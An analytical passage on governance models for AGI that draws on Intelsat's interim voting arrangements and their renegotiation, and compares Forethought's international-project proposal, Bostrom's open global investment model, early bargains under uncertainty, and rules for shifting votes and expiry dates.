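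Votes were based on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 61 per cent. Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent between them, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent. (Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1 per cent, but 83 per cent of that is just below half.) On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed other members' votes worth another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so it needed at least one European vote. If members could not agree within sixty days on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could no longer block the decision.

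The agreement also set a timetable for its own replacement. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the members' committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The new agreement had to protect existing investments and give every party a say in general policy. But if the talks failed, the interim agreement, including the American majority, would stay in force with no expiry date.

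The conference opened in February 1969, and the talks lasted more than two years. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new agreement needed approval from two thirds of the parties, together holding at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have kept the old arrangement by refusing to approve the new one.

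The 1973 agreement capped the American vote and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, ended COMSAT's management of the system. It also tied each member's investment share to its use of the satellites, so that shares would adjust without a vote.

Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to support it. The members privatised it in 2001. The amended treaty, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2009), leaves the satellites to a company but includes a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" to protect service to countries that depend on them. Intelsat lasted 37 years as an intergovernmental operator, less than half as long as the UN has. But by 1969 it had built the global network it was founded to build, and its members twice replaced its rules without a crisis.

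### Why the United States agreed to renegotiate

The timetable alone does not explain the outcome. The UN Charter also set a date for considering a review, but the review conference never met. When the NPT's parties reached their deadline in 1995, they extended the treaty indefinitely, which removed the need for any later decision on extension.

The United States gave up less in the Intelsat renegotiation than it might seem, because the decisions it cared about most had been made early. The most important was the choice of satellite. AT&T favoured medium-orbit satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. The American government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations that poorer countries could afford. Once Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, a voting majority mattered less to the United States.

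Both sides also expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans wanted a second negotiation because they thought they would be stronger by then. The Americans saw promises about the permanent agreement as a concession they had to make for early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Above all, the United States needed the other members. A telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and an international body allocated the radio frequencies, with one vote for each country. The United States could have launched the satellites alone, but *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the country wanted the public-relations benefits of working through an international organisation and was willing to give up some control for them. Imposing permanent American control would have spoiled those benefits.

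### An interim project to build AGI

MacAskill models a joint project to build AGI on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training the most powerful models outside the project.

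The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 per cent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only governments could vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to amend the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

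The limit on American control is less secure than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, enough to pass major decisions by itself. The requirement for the founders' agreement would prevent this, but MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves it out. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and doesn't plan to develop the proposal further.

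He and Hadshar argue that weighted votes would make the plan more acceptable to the United States, which stayed out of the International Seabed Authority after failing to get them. They also argue that one vote per country would be undemocratic, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They want fixed votes so that no country can gain control by multiplying its population. They want an interim structure because designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people could do it better later, with help from AI. Forethought admits that fixed votes could fall out of line with population, and an interim structure would also limit how long that could last.

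An important difference between Intelsat and an AGI project is that the American lead in satellites was likely to shrink, whereas a lead in AI might grow. Forethought concedes that a growing lead might make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control. But the United States now depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, while in 1964 it needed no ally's technology. That gives its partners more to bargain with, at least until it has enough chips of its own.

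### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes a rival model that needs no founding treaty. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom describes this model as close to the status quo and says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction.

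In this model, a country that wants more influence can buy shares, so voting power can shift without a rule change. Company law is also familiar and well tested, while a new treaty organisation would take years to set up. Bostrom argues that even ownership by the world's investors would be less unequal than an American national project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of humanity.

But how easily shares can be bought depends on their owners and the host government. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares, which the company might reserve for founders, carry 1,000. One special share could then outvote 999 ordinary ones, a privilege much like those entrenched in 1945. The larger weakness is the host government's promise, which is hardest to keep when the company becomes powerful enough to be worth seizing. Bostrom would spread data centres across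 several countries and let foreign governments shut them down, which would make seizure less rewarding but perhaps not prevent it.

### The case for deciding early

Postponing decisions can rule out bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares these bargains to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

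In the essay's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values every tenfold increase equally, so its satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of what it gets, which is 4 for winning and 0 for losing. The gamble is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to an even split, each would get 5,000.

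The gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | about 900 |

The odds might also become more even, but the essay shows that both sides should still expect to lose by waiting, because a move away from even odds would reduce the gain by more than an equal move towards them would increase it. The leader has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it enough to make signing now worthwhile.

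This argument depends heavily on how governments value resources. If a government valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000, the even gamble would be worth as much to it as the even split, and it would gain nothing from a deal. The two sides must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, as rivals in a race may well think, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no split could satisfy both.

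People might also sign away things they do not yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people soon sold theirs for very little. Forethought therefore suggests limiting how much anyone can commit and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the author's summary of the essay (finm, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, 2026), proposes agreeing only on general principles now and leaving wiser people to work out the terms. This would reduce the risk of a foolish bargain, but it would give the losing side less of the certainty that insurance is supposed to provide.

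### Four rules for the same shift in power

A hypothetical institution shows why the rule for changing votes matters. Members A, B and C have 52, 28 and 20 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes, so A can make them alone. Amendments, including changes to the members' votes, need 85 per cent, and since each member has more than 15, all three must agree. Ten years later, the members' shares of real power, meaning what they could achieve outside the institution, are 30, 50 and 20 per cent.

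With fixed shares, A still makes every ordinary decision, although B and C together have 70 per cent of the real power. Changing the shares would take an amendment, which A can refuse. Even C, whose share would stay the same, could demand something in return for its agreement. If they can't agree, B can put up with the rules, ignore them or build a parallel institution.

If the members review shares regularly and change them by consent, as at the IMF, all three must still agree. But a review gives B a chance to offer A money or threaten to leave. A might accept 40 per cent, losing its majority but keeping its power to block amendments. If the members cannot agree, the old shares remain.

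Automatic re-indexing would change the votes to 30, 50 and 20 without anyone's agreement, much as Intelsat's later rules tied shares to use. A could stop it only with an amendment, which B would block. B would then need one partner to pass an ordinary decision, and A and C could pass nothing without B. If B's share rose to 51 per cent, it could pass ordinary decisions alone. A cap like Intelsat's would prevent that. With B held to 40 per cent and the other two dividing the excess in proportion to their shares, the votes would be 36, 40 and 24, and any two members could outvote the third. The members would still have to agree at the start on how to measure power and who measures it.

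Under an expiry clause, all three must sign a new agreement to keep the institution going with its full membership. If the old rules continue by default until the members replace them, as at Intelsat, A gains by stalling. If the institution closes by default, B gains, because B is the strongest of the three outside it.

| Rule | Who must agree to new shares | If nobody agrees | Who gains from deadlock |
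|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | A, B and C | 52, 28, 20 | A |
| Change by consent | A, B and C | 52, 28, 20 | A |
| Automatic re-indexing | Nobody | 30, 50, 20 | B |
| Expiry, old rules continue | A, B and C | 52, 28, 20 | A |
| Expiry, institution closes | A, B and C | No votes | B |

Re-indexing looks fairest here because A has become weaker. Suppose instead that A wins an AI race and real power becomes 80, 12 and 8. Fixed shares would now protect B and C, because each could still veto amendments. Re-indexing would remove those separate vetoes, since A could reach 85 per cent with the support of either B or C. If the institution closed, B and C would face A with no protection. Founders who don't know which way power will move therefore cannot be sure that any one of these rules will restrain the strongest member.

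### What makes an expiry date hold

An expiry date is of little use if the strongest member no longer needs the others by then. Forethought accepts that new terms would reflect the new balance of power, so a fixed-term deal would lose much of its value as insurance. Members might also race to be strongest at renewal, and the deal could collapse before its term ended.

One remedy is to make failure bad for whoever is in control. MacAskill's design includes tools that could do this, though he intends them to stop the United States from seizing the project. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down its data centres. If it is technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The founders could arrange for the project to stop at the expiry date unless enough of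 them renewed it. But half the computing power would be in the United States, and a government that had copied the unlocked weights to other data centres could ignore the switches. A shutdown might also let a rival outside the project take the lead, which would make the threat of one hard to believe.

Renegotiating five years after AGI could be much too late, because by then the United States might not need foreign chips or expertise. An earlier date, or several short terms, would have members renegotiate while they still depended on one another. But they would know less about the world they were designing rules for, and learning more was the main reason to wait.

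Founders could also make some promises permanent and the rest temporary. Intelsat's interim agreement did a little of this by requiring any successor to protect members' investments and give them all a say. An AI treaty could permanently guarantee each country a minimum share of resources and protection from attack, but let its voting rules expire. The guarantees would provide most of the insurance that early deals are meant to offer, without permanently fixing who makes the decisions.

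Someone would still have to enforce those guarantees against the strongest member. AI systems built to uphold the treaty might be able to do this, and they could enforce an end date as strictly as any other clause. But if members removed the end date, the same systems could make the treaty permanent, so the end date needs stronger protection than the other clauses. The NPT allowed a bare majority of its parties to extend it indefinitely. Founders who wanted to prevent this could allow renewal only for another fixed term and require every member's consent to change that rule.
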